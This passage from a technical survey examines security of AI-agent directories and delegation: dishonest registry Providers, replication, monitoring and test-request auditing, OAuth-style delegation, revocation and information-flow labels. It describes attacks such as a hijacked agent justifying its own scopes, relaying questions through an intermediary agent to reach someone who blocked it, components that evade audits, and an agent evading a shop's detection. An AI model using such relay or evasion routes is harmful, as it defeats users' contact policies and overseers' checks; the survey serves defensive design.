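Bob's signatures stop a dishonest Provider from altering his agent's address or keys, or inventing one-time keys, without detection. The Provider could still send an outdated address, because the signed statements have no date.

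This protection depends on a certificate authority that the Provider does not control, and SAGA's prototype did not have one. An attacker who controlled both the Provider and the certificate authority could certify a new key in Bob's name, sign a false entry with it, and direct Alice's agent to a different machine.

Even with an independent authority, signatures do not stop a dishonest Provider from granting permissions beyond Bob's policy. Bob's signature on a one-time key does not name the recipient, so the Provider can give all of Bob's unused keys to Mallory's agent, and every key will be genuine. MAGIQ's Provider could similarly sign a permission for an agent that Bob's policy excludes. Bob's best defence is to have his own agent keep a copy of the policy and check each new caller against it. Laws and colleagues caution that Mallory would still have the address and a key, and could try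 again under another identity.

Signatures also cannot reveal that the Provider has wrongly refused contact. If the Provider tells Alice's agent that Bob's policy forbids contact, the agent cannot check this because it cannot see the policy.

If the Provider skips the identity check, the signed records won't show it either. Bob's agent sees Alice's certificate and the Provider's confirmation that her agent is registered, but neither proves that the identity service confirmed she is a real person. The identity service could sign its answer and other agents could ask to see it, though Alice might then reveal more about herself to every agent she contacted.

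Signing the contact policy would let an honest controller (the protocol manager and access control engine together) detect whether the database had altered it. A dishonest access control engine could still ignore the policy.

### Replicas that have to agree

The first remedy, SAGA-BFT, replaces SAGA's crash-tolerant replication with a protocol that tolerates "Byzantine" faults, in which a faulty machine may do anything, including send false messages. Tolerating f such replicas takes 3f + 1 replicas in total, up from the 2f + 1 needed when replicas fail only by crashing.

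To tolerate one dishonest replica, the Provider needs at least four replicas, and three of them must agree on each decision. Any two groups of three share at least two replicas, and at least one of those is honest. The honest replica will not confirm two contradictory records, so the Provider cannot give Alice one version of the registry and Bob another. With only three replicas and groups of two, the one replica that both groups share could be the dishonest one.

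SAGA-BFT replicates both the controller and the database, so one dishonest machine cannot decide on its own whether to allow contact. But the replicas must exchange messages, and the number of messages grows roughly with the square of the number of replicas.

Agreement among replicas does not stop leaks, since every replica holds a copy of the data. Laws and colleagues acknowledge this for personal data, but the same problem also affects one of their forbidden-contact attacks, in which the database leaks Bob's unused one-time keys. They class this as an attack on integrity, which SAGA-BFT is supposed to prevent. Yet one dishonest replica could leak the keys on its own, and Bob's agent would accept them. To prevent this, each permission could name its holder and carry signatures from several replicas.

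The guarantee also assumes that the attacker controls no more than f replicas. If one dishonest company runs them all, it can make them agree on whatever it wants. Protecting against the company would require independent organisations to run the replicas.

### Monitoring the logs

The second remedy, SAGA-MON, leaves SAGA's ordinary replication in place and looks for misbehaviour. The cloud operator runs a program called the verifier, which compares the requests and responses passing through the Provider with the changes that appear in the database. Each request has an identifier, so the verifier can match the two records. It checks that:

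- every successful request produced the change it asked for;
- no change appeared without a request;
- every decision to allow or refuse contact matched the policy, counter and one-time keys stored at that moment.

If Bob revokes his agent and the database does not change within a set time, the verifier reports a suppressed request. Laws and colleagues set this time to 100 milliseconds to nearly eliminate false alarms when the controller and the database are on opposite coasts of the United States. After an alarm, the operator restores the compromised component from a clean copy.

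Monitoring shifts trust from the Provider to the cloud operator, although cloud insiders are one of the threats that motivated the work. The verifier also reads traffic in unencrypted form, including passwords and contact requests, so these could leak from it too. Neither of its two main records contains the identity service's answer, so the verifier would probably miss a skipped identity check unless the operator added a third record.

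### Auditing with test requests

Users can run the third remedy, SAGA-AUD, without the operator's help. An auditor makes requests whose correct answers are known in advance:

1. It tries to register a user with invalid credentials, which the Provider should reject.
2. It registers an agent, revokes it and tries to reach it, which should fail.
3. It registers two agents whose policies forbid contact, and tries to connect them.
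4. It registers two agents whose policies allow contact, and checks that the Provider lets them connect.

Let α be the probability that the Provider misbehaves on a given request, q the probability that a check detects misbehaviour when it occurs, and m the number of checks in a cycle. If the checks are independent, the probability of detection in one cycle is:

s = 1 − (1 − αq)ᵐ

With one cycle every δ seconds, the expected time to detection is δ / s. In their analysis, Laws and colleagues use four checks every 15 seconds and assume that each check always detects an attack on it (q = 1). If the Provider misbehaves on 30% of requests:

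s = 1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76

The auditor has a 76% chance of detecting the Provider's misbehaviour in each cycle and takes about 20 seconds on average to detect it. After four cycles, or one minute, the chance of detection is 99.7% (1 − 0.7¹⁶). A Provider that misbehaved on only 1% of requests would go undetected for a little over six minutes on average.

These figures apply to a Provider that misbehaves at random. A Provider that wanted to let Mallory reach Bob could break the rules for that one pair of agents and treat everyone else correctly. The auditor's test agents would never encounter this attack, however often the auditor ran the checks. Bob could audit the Provider himself, but the listed checks use newly registered agents, so they could still miss an attack that targets only his calendar agent.

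The auditor must also look like an ordinary user, or the Provider can detect the tests and behave well only during them. This is difficult when a cycle runs every 15 seconds. If the auditor registers new agents for every cycle, as the description suggests, it registers five each time, or 20 a minute. Limiting each user to one cycle a day would require 5,760 users.

### Stronger protection for sensitive agents

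The fourth remedy, SAGA-HYB, divides users and agents among several "shards", each with its own controller and database. A router sends each request to the right shard. Agents that handle sensitive data go on shards protected by Byzantine replication, and the rest go on monitored shards, which have less overhead. An attacker who takes over one shard can tamper only with the records it holds.

The division into shards protects Bob's policy better than it protects him from other people's agents. If a cheaper shard admits Mallory without checking her identity, her agent may still contact Bob's highly protected agent if his policy is broad enough to include her. Everyone therefore depends to some extent on the weakest identity check in the system.

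### What the tests measured

Laws and colleagues ran all the versions in containers on one 16-core workstation. Ordinary SAGA used three replicas of the RethinkDB database, and SAGA-BFT used four replicas of BigchainDB, which has Byzantine agreement built in. To estimate delays for real tasks, they assumed agents in Europe and Asia, a controller in the eastern United States and a database in the western United States.

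| Version | What it does about misbehaviour | Throughput compared with SAGA | Authorisation delay per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGA | Nothing | 100% | 0.32 s |
| SAGA-MON | Detects it | About 95% | Under 0.34 s |
| SAGA-AUD | Detects it | About 85% | Under 0.34 s |
| SAGA-BFT | Prevents it, except leaks | About 1% | 2.45 s |
| SAGA-HYB, 1 shard in 10 with SAGA-BFT | Prevents or detects it, depending on the shard | Depends on the mix | 0.63 s on average |

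The 85% figure for auditing comes from a test in which audit requests made up a quarter of all traffic. Less frequent audits would use less capacity but detect attacks more slowly.

Most users could tolerate SAGA-BFT's delay, since a calendar task that took 9.2 seconds with ordinary SAGA would take about 11.4. The loss of capacity is much harder to accept, because a Provider might need a hundred times as much hardware to handle the same load. Both estimates are probably too low. The throughput tests replicated only the database, which accounts for most of the work, and left out the replicated controller. The delay estimates are based on database replicas that all share one local network, but independent organisations would probably run them in different places.

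The hybrid's delay averages about twice SAGA's across the shards. Agents on the replicated shard would still wait about 2.5 seconds, while those on the other nine would wait about 0.4 seconds. The hybrid saves time and hardware by giving most agents weaker protection.

To test detection, Laws and colleagues built a controller that corrupted 30% of requests, chosen at random across all users. Over 60 seconds, monitoring caught every attack after a short delay, and auditing caught as many as the formula predicted. The test did not include skipped identity checks, so only three of the four audit checks could detect anything. It also did not include attacks aimed at a single user, which auditing is worst at detecting.

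Monitoring is the best value of the four options if users trust the cloud operator. If they don't, auditing is the only option they can carry out themselves, and it works best against widespread misbehaviour. Full replication makes sense for a small number of agents whose contacts are especially important, such as agents that can move money.

### What an honest Provider still learns

Even a Provider that follows every rule learns which agent asks to contact which, and when. If Alice's agent contacts an employment lawyer's agent every day for a week, the Provider can guess, without reading any messages, that she has a dispute at work. It also sees refused requests and stores contact policies that show whom Bob has blocked, and none of the four remedies reduces what the Provider learns in these ways.

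Short-lived tokens put tighter limits on a hijacked agent, but they also reduce honest users' privacy by making the Provider's record more detailed. With a 24-hour token, Alice's agent may need to ask the Provider only once a day. With one-minute tokens, it has to keep asking, so the Provider can tell roughly how long the two agents kept talking.

The simplest improvement is for the Provider to keep fewer records. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a technical paper on the discovery system of that name, recommends that operators keep only the query logs they need and restrict who can read them. Users would have to trust the operator to delete the rest. Deletion also conflicts with monitoring, which requires a complete record at least until the verifier has checked it.

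*Agent Identity URI Scheme* (2026), a proposal for naming and finding agents, lists three ways to hide queries to an open directory. All three cause further problems when a Provider has to enforce contact policies.

| Method | How it works | Price in an open directory | Further problem with a Provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onion routing | The query passes through several relays, which hide where it came from | Delay | The Provider still needs the agent's identity to apply the policy |
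| Decoy queries | The agent mixes false queries with real ones | More traffic | Each permitted decoy uses up a contact and, in SAGA, a one-time key |
| Caching | The agent reuses earlier answers | Out-of-date answers | A saved permission may keep working after Bob blocks the agent |

The same proposal mentions private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique for fetching a record without the server learning which one, but leaves it out of scope. A Provider using its basic form would not know whose policy to apply.

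*Beyond DNS* (2025), which describes an agent index called NANDA, suggests that a third party could host a second copy of an agent's details, so that the agent and the index operator would not see who looked them up. This requires more infrastructure, and the third party may see who is making the requests unless they also pass through an anonymising network, which adds delay. The third party would also have to enforce Bob's contact policy.

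Zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove a statement without revealing anything else, might fit better. *Agent Discovery in Internet of Agents* (2025) suggests them for proving what an agent can do without exposing sensitive details. Alice's agent could perhaps use one to prove that it belongs to company.com without giving its name. The Provider would still have to count the agent's contacts, so the agent would need one fixed pseudonym for Bob's agent and a different one for Carol's. This would take more computation and make abuse harder to trace, and tracing abuse is one of the main reasons to have a Provider.

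### Several Providers working together

If users could choose among several Providers, no single Provider would see everyone's contacts or could shut a user out of the whole system. Syros and colleagues write that SAGA could support several Providers, but that someone still has to design the protocols.

Two Providers might divide the checking of MAGIQ's two-sided policies. Suppose Alice uses Provider P and Bob uses Provider Q. P could check Alice's send rule and Q could check Bob's receive rule, each with its own counter. The smaller budget would still apply, since either Provider could refuse contact. Neither would need to see the other user's policy. Bob's agent would accept only permissions signed by Q, so a dishonest P could ignore Alice's limits but not Bob's.

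The two Providers would need a rule for failed requests, since P might have lowered its counter before Q refused. Both would also learn about each contact between their users. The hardest problem is identity, because Q would have to rely on P to check that Alice is a real person. If P admitted anyone who paid, Q would need to find out and stop accepting P's users.

Zhang and colleagues address that last problem with a central root that keeps a list of approved registries. If a registry turns malicious, the root removes it and notifies the services that answer searches. Somebody still has to detect the malicious registry, and a dishonest root could remove an honest one.

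Xu spreads this power more widely in OpenAgenet. A committee can decide which organisations may run parts of the system. A minimum number of members must agree, and the decisions are recorded on a blockchain. An organisation needs both the committee's approval and a credential from the root. But each network has only one root, and Xu leaves connections between separately governed networks to future specifications.

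*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) relies less on the registry. Each agent presents signed credentials for its skills and tools, and the agent that finds it verifies them directly. A dishonest registry could therefore hide an agent but not invent credentials for it. The paper sets out the architecture and leaves proofs and performance tests to later work. Laws and colleagues point out that AGNTCY's directory, which also avoids a central authority, does not account for compromised machines within its shared index.

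These designs mainly help agents identify the agents they find, but do not have two registries jointly enforce Alice's and Bob's contact policies. The survey *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds a similar gap in authorisation between organisations generally. Many of the technical components exist, but nobody has combined them into a workable specification, which will require agreement on governance that no single standards body can currently provide. For now, SAGA and MAGIQ require Alice and Bob to register their agents with the same Provider.

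## How does a user's authority reach outside services and further agents?

SAGA and MAGIQ control whether Alice's agent may contact Bob's, but they do not cover what her agent may do in her own accounts. If she asks it to arrange a trip, it has to read a calendar stored by one company, buy a ticket from another, and perhaps pass part of the work to a booking agent run by a third. None of these companies knows Alice's agent, and each needs evidence of what she has allowed it to do.

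### How OAuth gives an application access

OAuth lets a user give an application limited access to an account without giving it their password. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an online calendar that reads a traveller's itinerary from an airline. The calendar is the "client", which requests access, and the airline runs the "resource server", which holds the data. The calendar company and the airline may have no other connection.

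If Alice's agent is the client and wants to read her calendar, the usual exchange is:

1. The agent sends Alice to the calendar company's authorisation server, with a list of the scopes it wants. A scope is a named permission, such as "read calendar".
2. Alice logs in there, sees which application is asking and for what, and consents.
3. The server passes the agent a short-lived code through Alice's browser, and the agent exchanges the code for an access token.
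4. The agent attaches the token to each request. The calendar service checks that the token is valid and that its scopes cover the request.

The agent can keep using the token while Alice is offline, which South and colleagues describe as a key requirement behind OAuth. This suits an agent that works overnight, but Alice won't be there to notice a mistake.

The calendar company decides which scopes exist. If it offers only "read calendar", Alice cannot limit her agent to this week's events. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues similarly object in *PAuth* that OAuth grants permission for a kind of operation, such as transferring money, when the task calls for a particular one, such as transferring $100 to Bob. They propose that giving an agent a task should authorise only the operations the task implies.

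### Acting as Alice or on her behalf

An access token that names only Alice lets the agent impersonate her, just as her password would. For a service to see that the agent is acting on her behalf, the token must name the agent too. OAuth's token exchange standard, published in 2020, has an "actor" field for naming the agent. These fields can be nested, so a booking agent's token could name the booking agent as the current actor and Alice's calendar agent as an earlier one. Under the standard, services base their decisions on the user and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information only, so a suspicious agent earlier in the chain would not be grounds for refusing a request.

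### Three tokens for one agent

South and colleagues extend OpenID Connect, the login standard that SAGA and MAGIQ suggest for checking users. Alice logs in to an OpenID Provider, the service that vouches for her identity, and registers her agent there. She then signs a new kind of token that authorises the agent to act for her. The agent can present three tokens to a service:

| Token | What it contains | What it tells the service |
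|---|---|---|
| User's ID token | Information about Alice, signed by the OpenID Provider | Which person the agent represents |
| Agent-ID token | The agent's identifier and, optionally, its abilities and limitations | That it is dealing with an AI agent, and which one |
| Delegation token | References to the other two tokens, the permissions and their conditions, signed by Alice | That Alice gave this agent these permissions |

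The references can be hashes. If Mallory attached Alice's delegation token to the agent-ID token of her own agent, the hash would not match.

An agent's listed limitations can matter as much as its permissions. South and colleagues describe a doctor whose agent logs in to a medical portal with ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as a doctor and gives it the full patient record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can process only text, so it recommends a diagnosis without using the video and adds a routine caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If the agent-ID token had recorded that the agent could not process video, the portal could have requested a human review.

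A service needs Alice's public key to check her signature on the delegation token. Her ID token is the kind people get when they log in to a website, which does not normally contain the user's public key. The service would need another trustworthy way to find the key, which the design does not provide. SAGA and MAGIQ avoid this problem by giving each user a certificate.

A dishonest service could also copy the tokens. If Alice's agent shows all three to a fake shop, the shop could try to use them at her bank. To prevent this, the delegation token could name the service it is meant for, or the bank could make the agent prove that it holds a private key linked to its agent-ID token. South and colleagues point out that OpenID Connect already has well-tested support for restricting a token to one recipient.

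The OpenID Provider might be able to log which services Alice's agent visits. As an alternative, South and colleagues suggest verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that an agent presents directly to a service. Alice could then disclose only the facts that the service needs. But services would have to rebuild features such as revocation, which OpenID Connect already provides, so South and colleagues expect a mix of the two to be most practical.

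### Choosing limits that fit the task

South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks, such as "draft a financial report", from limits on resources, such as particular files or websites. They recommend starting with resources, because ordinary software can enforce those limits even if an attacker has tricked the language model.

An example from South and colleagues, in which a model turns plain-language limits into formal rules, shows how an error could get past the user's review. A user allows an agent into the directories for "projectAlpha" but not into the financial folders, and the model writes a rule that denies access to "financials2023". That rule would not cover a "financials2024" folder created later. The user could compare the rule with the existing folders and find nothing wrong. Asking the user about each doubtful case would help, but South and colleagues warn that people who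 see too many requests start approving them without reading them.

*Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) gives more of this work to the authorisation server. In this design, developed at Cisco, the server compares the meaning of an agent's request with the agent's task and issues a token with only the scopes that match. For example, if Alice's agent has the task "find a free hour this week" but asks to read and edit her calendar and read her contacts, the server should grant only permission to read the calendar.

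Unlike checking a signature, this comparison is a matter of judgement, so it can be wrong. For example, "Arrange a dinner with Carol" may require Alice's contacts, depending on whether the agent already has Carol's address. The server also needs a reliable description of the task. If a hijacked agent could write its own description, it could justify whatever scopes it requested.

Agents that delegate work also have to choose how much access to give their subagents. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) trains a model to give its subagents narrower permissions. In one case study, a main agent had to decide whether satellite images and survey records justified changing a boundary. It assigned the images to one subagent, the survey measurements to another, and the legal definition of the boundary to a third. The trained model gave each subagent fewer tools and access to fewer files than the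 untrained model had, and the team still completed the task. A single case cannot show how often narrower permissions would leave a subagent without something it needed.

Alice's agent can act without holding the credential. In SUDP, one of the systems that Zhou and Zhang survey, the user approves a standard description of an operation. A separate program keeps the user's credentials, checks the approval and carries out the matching operation. This would suit the $100 transfer to Bob, but it would be tedious for a search with fifty small steps.

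### From Alice to her agent to a booking agent

Alice lets her calendar agent read and edit her calendar for the rest of the month. The calendar agent passes a flight search to a booking agent and lets it read this week's calendar until midnight. The booking agent then asks a hotel agent to find a room.

Attenuation is the rule that authority can only stay the same or shrink each time an agent passes it on. If G₁ is the set of actions that Alice's grant allows, G₂ the set that the next grant allows, and so on, the last agent in the chain may do only what every grant allows:

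authority = G₁ ∩ G₂ ∩ … ∩ Gₙ

Its permission also ends at the earliest expiry time in the chain. The booking agent therefore cannot give the hotel agent more than it received:

| What the booking agent tries to pass on | What the hotel agent gets |
|---|---|
| Read Thursday and Friday, until midnight | Read Thursday and Friday, until midnight |
| Read the whole year, until midnight | Read this week, until midnight |
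| Read and edit this week, until midnight | Read this week, until midnight |
| Read this week, until Sunday | Read this week, until midnight |

The calendar service can enforce the rule by collecting the signed grants and checking each one. Macaroons, a token format from 2014, achieve the same result with a chain of keyed hashes. The calendar service has a secret key K and gives Alice's calendar agent the value t₀. Each agent that passes the token on can add a restriction:

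t₀ = H(K, "Alice's calendar, this month")

t₁ = H(t₀, "read only, this week, until midnight")

t₂ = H(t₁, "Thursday and Friday only")

The calendar agent gives the booking agent t₁ and the text of the restrictions, but not t₀. The booking agent can calculate t₂ and pass it on without asking anyone. To remove "read only, this week", it would need t₀, which it cannot recover from t₁. The calendar service has K, so it can recompute the chain and detect a missing or altered restriction.

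In this simple form, the token works for anyone who has a copy, and it does not record who passed it on. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft, treats that record as essential, because the basis for an agent's authority becomes unclear if nobody can trace it back to the original user. The restrictions could name each holder, but the service would then also have to verify that the agent presenting the token is the one named.

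Attenuation does not control totals either. If Alice lets the booking agent spend $500, it could give the flight agent and the hotel agent $500 each. Neither grant exceeds the booking agent's own limit, but together the two agents could spend $1,000. To prevent this, the booking agent could divide the money in advance, or the agents could draw on one shared counter. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, Bounded Agents, that keeps shared budgets. They point out that its guarantee assumes the system admits actions one at a time. Otherwise, it could approve two simultaneous purchases against the same $500.

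### Checking authority at each action

A token records what Alice allowed when the server issued it. If her employer removes her access to a document an hour later, the token may keep working until it expires unless the service rechecks it. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, argue that tokens with fixed contents are a poor fit for agents, which may choose actions that nobody listed in advance and pass tasks to other agents.

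Ibrahim and Li of Huawei borrow the idea of delegation from contract law, where a person gives a duty to somebody else, who then owes it to a third party. The delegation can have conditions. For instance, an employee might let her email agent read her mailbox only while it is running inside the company network. The system checks these conditions whenever the agent acts.

The framework stores permissions as relations in a graph. Each relation has the form (object, relation, subject), as in:

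(travel budget, viewer, Alice)

To decide whether Alice may view the travel budget, the system checks whether the graph connects her to it as a viewer, either directly or through a group. A relation can have a condition, and the system ignores the relation whenever the condition is false.

Ibrahim and Li add relations for delegation and scope to this graph without rewriting the organisation's existing rules. Both the existing and the added rules must allow an action. Alice's agent therefore cannot open a document that Alice cannot, and a scope such as "edit proposals but not budgets" can restrict the agent further. If the agent passes a task on, the system follows the chain of delegations back to Alice. Ibrahim and Li support the framework with formal proofs and performance tests on large synthetic policies.

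The approach fits a company that can see all its own documents, employees and agents. An airline is unlikely to have access to the graph kept by Alice's employer, so it would have to query the employer on every request or accept a statement signed by the employer. A signed statement brings back the problem of outdated information.

### What happens when Alice withdraws a grant?

In a single chain, if Alice withdraws her grant to the calendar agent, the booking agent and the hotel agent should lose their authority too, because both got it through the calendar agent.

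Agents can also share helpers. Suppose Alice authorises a calendar agent and an expenses agent, and both of them authorise the same booking agent, which in turn authorises a hotel agent. If the calendar agent withdraws its grant, the booking agent should still be able to work for the expenses agent. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define exactly who should lose authority. Let G be the graph of grants and reach(G) the set of agents connected to Alice by a chain of valid grants. When somebody withdraws grant e, the agents that lose authority are:

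T = reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

The backslash means "except". An agent loses authority only if every chain from Alice to that agent included the withdrawn grant. In the example, T is empty because the booking agent and the hotel agent are still connected to Alice through the expenses agent.

Simpler methods can cancel too much or too little. Cancelling everything below the withdrawn grant would stop the booking agent and the hotel agent, although both are still authorised. Cancelling only within the calendar agent's company could leave a hotel agent at another company active, even if the agent had no other source of authority.

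A system that withdraws several grants at once has to consider them together. If the calendar agent and the expenses agent both withdraw their grants to the booking agent, the booking agent should stop. But a system that considered each withdrawal separately would find that the other grant remained, and would cancel nothing. In tests on random graphs, Liu and colleagues found that combining separately calculated results missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

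They also ran 25 combinations of workflows and inputs in LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents. In 13 of them, at least one agent had received authority from more than one other agent. They then replayed 1,960 withdrawals:

| Method | Withdrawals handled exactly | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| VERA's rule | 100% | None |
| Cancel everything below | 35.7% | Stopped the shared agent in all 320 cases where it should have continued |
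| Cancel within one organisation | 49.0% | Missed agents in all 880 cases that crossed organisations |

VERA scored perfectly because the test used VERA's own rule as the correct answer. The other two results are more informative, but Liu and colleagues designed the workflows, so the percentages do not measure how often these failures happen in ordinary use.

The rule also has to apply to each permission separately. Suppose the calendar agent allowed the booking agent to read the whole week, and the expenses agent allowed it to read only Thursday. If the first grant is withdrawn, the booking agent should still be able to read Thursday but not the rest of the week. A system that checked only whether the booking agent still had some connection to Alice would let it keep reading the whole week.

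Services can verify the result from signed records without consulting a central authority. For a graph of 2,000 agents, this took just under half a second in tests, and a service would need to do it only when news of a withdrawal arrived. But Liu and colleagues leave the delivery of that news to other systems. They suggest estimating the remaining exposure as:

v × (token lifetime + delivery delay)

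where v is the number of actions per minute. A booking agent that makes two requests a minute, with a five-minute token and a one-minute delay, could make about 12 more requests after Alice withdrew her permission. It could also keep a copy of anything it had already read.

### Standards in late 2026

Standards for logging an agent in to a service are more developed than standards for passing authority from one agent to another. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the main protocol for connecting agents to tools, uses OAuth 2.1 for authorisation. According to Ibrahim and Li, OAuth 2.1 protects the exchange of tokens better than the previous version but handles delegation and scope in the same way. Zhou and Zhang find that MCP and A2A standardise authentication but offer only coarse scopes.

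The Agent Passport System, a February 2026 draft at the IETF, addresses delegation, but it is only a proposal and has no official standing. Liu and colleagues report that it gives each agent a single parent, so it can cancel a whole branch at once but cannot represent a booking agent that works for two other agents. The IETF's new working group on agent discovery has left identity management out of its remit.

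The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, published *Identity Management for Agentic AI* in October 2025. The paper recommends to developers that credentials name both the user and the agent, but it does not define a finished protocol for this. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's report is a version 0.1 draft that sets out the problem. NIST's project starts with agents inside a single enterprise, so its first stage does not cover the chain from Alice to an outside booking agent.

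### When the user consents and the service does not

OAuth requires the service to cooperate by accepting tokens and deciding which scopes to offer. An agent that operates a web browser doesn't need that cooperation, because it can use Alice's logged-in account and click the buttons she would have clicked, even if the service's operator doesn't want it there.

Amazon and the AI company Perplexity are in court over this question. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional Assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. In a cease-and-desist letter, Amazon (2025) complained that Perplexity was deliberately evading Amazon's efforts to identify the agent and appeared to be putting customers' data at risk. It also objected that Comet made shopping worse, for example by not offering to add a product to an existing delivery.

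Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, arguing that Perplexity could not go where Amazon had expressly told it not to, and that trespassing with code is no less unlawful than trespassing with a lockpick (Insurance Journal, 2025). Perplexity called the legal threat bullying and a danger to users' choice. It also argued that Amazon wanted to suppress a rival product that undermined Amazon's advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

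On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ruled for Amazon, finding strong evidence that Perplexity had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. She ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems, but the appeals court suspended the order during the appeal. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, an earlier case in which the appeals court held a company liable for continuing to use people's Facebook accounts after Facebook told it to stop, even though the account holders had given permission.

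On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit appeals court cancelled the order against Perplexity. The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges reasoned that the Assistant is a tool, not a person, and that the user is the one who accesses Amazon with its help.

How Comet works was central to this conclusion. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the browser runs on the user's own computer and fetches Amazon's pages itself. The Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions on what to do next. Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in an address at the checkout. Amazon replied that an agent does far more than display pages, and that Perplexity itself had likened the Assistant to an efficient human shopper. The judges held only that receiving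 screenshots and sending instructions does not in itself amount to entering Amazon's servers, and did not choose between the comparisons.

They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. The Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed the decision in *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*. It had joined two civil liberties groups in urging the court to reject Amazon's broader interpretation.

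The court found that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far. This is not a final judgment, and it does not establish that a user's permission is always enough. McCarthy (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the judges limited their decision to the meaning of "access" in this case and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways. According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

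This could shift the legal risk to Alice. In comments on McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users. He also expects courts to examine how much each AI company helps its users, since a company that helps enough might itself count as the one gaining access, though nobody yet knows how much is enough.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling and called the Assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint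 accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. New evidence about how Comet works could matter a great deal, because the August ruling depended on the technical account before the judges.

Amazon can also block agents. The evening before it filed the amended complaint, it began turning away Muse, Meta's AI assistant, because Meta had declined to remove Amazon from the service. Constantin reports that Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse cannot see users' passwords, which are kept in secure storage. An Amazon spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which the company believes should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

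The tokens proposed by South and colleagues would address some of Amazon's complaints. An agent could show that it was an agent, name its user and prove what the user had allowed, without handling a password. But a shop could use the same tokens to recognise the agent and block it, so agents that expect a refusal have a reason to keep impersonating their users. Agents are more likely to identify themselves if large services admit at least some of those that do.

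Alice's consent clearly should not override Bob's when her agent requests access to his calendar. A shop that is open to the public has a weaker case for refusing her agent, since Alice could make the same purchase by hand. It still has good reason to exclude an agent that mishandles passwords or overloads its servers. Wanting Alice to see its advertisements is a much less convincing reason, but as the law stands, Amazon's terms of service can exclude agents for either reason.

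## What can an authorised agent still do wrong?

Even if the Provider is honest, every signature is valid and both owners' policies allow the contact, Alice's agent could still trick Bob's agent into revealing Bob's secrets, or use it to get information from somebody who has blocked Alice's agent. Contact policies control which agents may talk to each other, but much of the harm comes from what the agents say.

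### Reaching Carol through Bob

Suppose Carol has blocked Alice's agent, but both women allow contact with Bob's. Alice's agent wants to know where Carol will be on Friday.

1. Alice's agent asks the Provider for permission to contact Carol's agent, and the Provider refuses.
2. Alice's agent gets permission to contact Bob's agent and asks it to find out Carol's plans.
3. Bob's agent gets permission to contact Carol's agent and asks the question under its own name.
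4. Carol's agent answers Bob's agent, which passes the answer to Alice's.

The Provider applied every policy correctly, and Carol's agent dealt only with an agent she had allowed. Longer chains reach many more people. If each agent may contact 10 others and none of their contacts overlap, a message can reach 10 agents directly, 100 through one intermediary and 1,000 through two.

Because MAGIQ's model covers only one hop, Alice's total budget for the task does not count the messages that Bob's agent exchanges with Carol's.

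Syros and colleagues rely on contact budgets to contain such spread, but the budgets would not stop this relay because it needs only one question on each link. A stronger defence of these systems is that people face the same problem, since Carol cannot stop Bob repeating what she tells him over the phone. But Bob may know that Carol is avoiding Alice, while his agent may not. Carol therefore needs a way to tell Bob's agent what it may do with her answer.

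### Labels that stay with the data

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes access control as a yes-or-no gate. Information-flow control continues after access is granted, by labelling data and tracking where it goes.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe Fides, a system from Microsoft that does this for a single agent. A label can list the people who may read a piece of data. When the agent combines two pieces, only people on both lists may read the result:

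readers(x combined with y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Suppose Carol's agent labels her Friday plans {Bob, Carol}, and Bob's calendar has the label {Alice, Bob}. If Bob's agent uses both to write a summary, the summary gets the label {Bob}. Before the agent sends anything, the software checks that:

recipients ⊆ readers(data)

*Flowsh* (2026), which applies information-flow control to an agent's command line, also lets data leave only if every recipient is allowed to read it. Alice is not on the list of people allowed to read Carol's plans, so the software would stop Bob's agent at step 4, however Alice's agent phrased its request.

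The software normally assumes that everything a language model has read could have influenced its answer. If Bob's agent has Carol's plans in its working text, the software puts Carol's label on even an unrelated reply to Alice. This is safe but blocks many harmless messages.

Labels also work less well between agents with different owners. Costa and colleagues assume that the agent's planning software and tools can be trusted, but Carol has no control over what Bob's agent runs. If an attacker takes over Bob's agent, it can discard the label on Carol's data and send the data anyway. Some systems surveyed by Zhou and Zhang track data between agents, but their protection depends on each agent passing on accurate labels.

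Fides stops an agent from sending Carol's plans to Alice, but not from revealing them through its behaviour. If Bob's agent cancels dinner with Alice whenever Carol is in town, Alice may work out where Carol is. Costa and colleagues estimate that the much stricter rule needed to prevent this would essentially stop an agent from doing anything publicly visible after it had read something secret.

### The confused deputy

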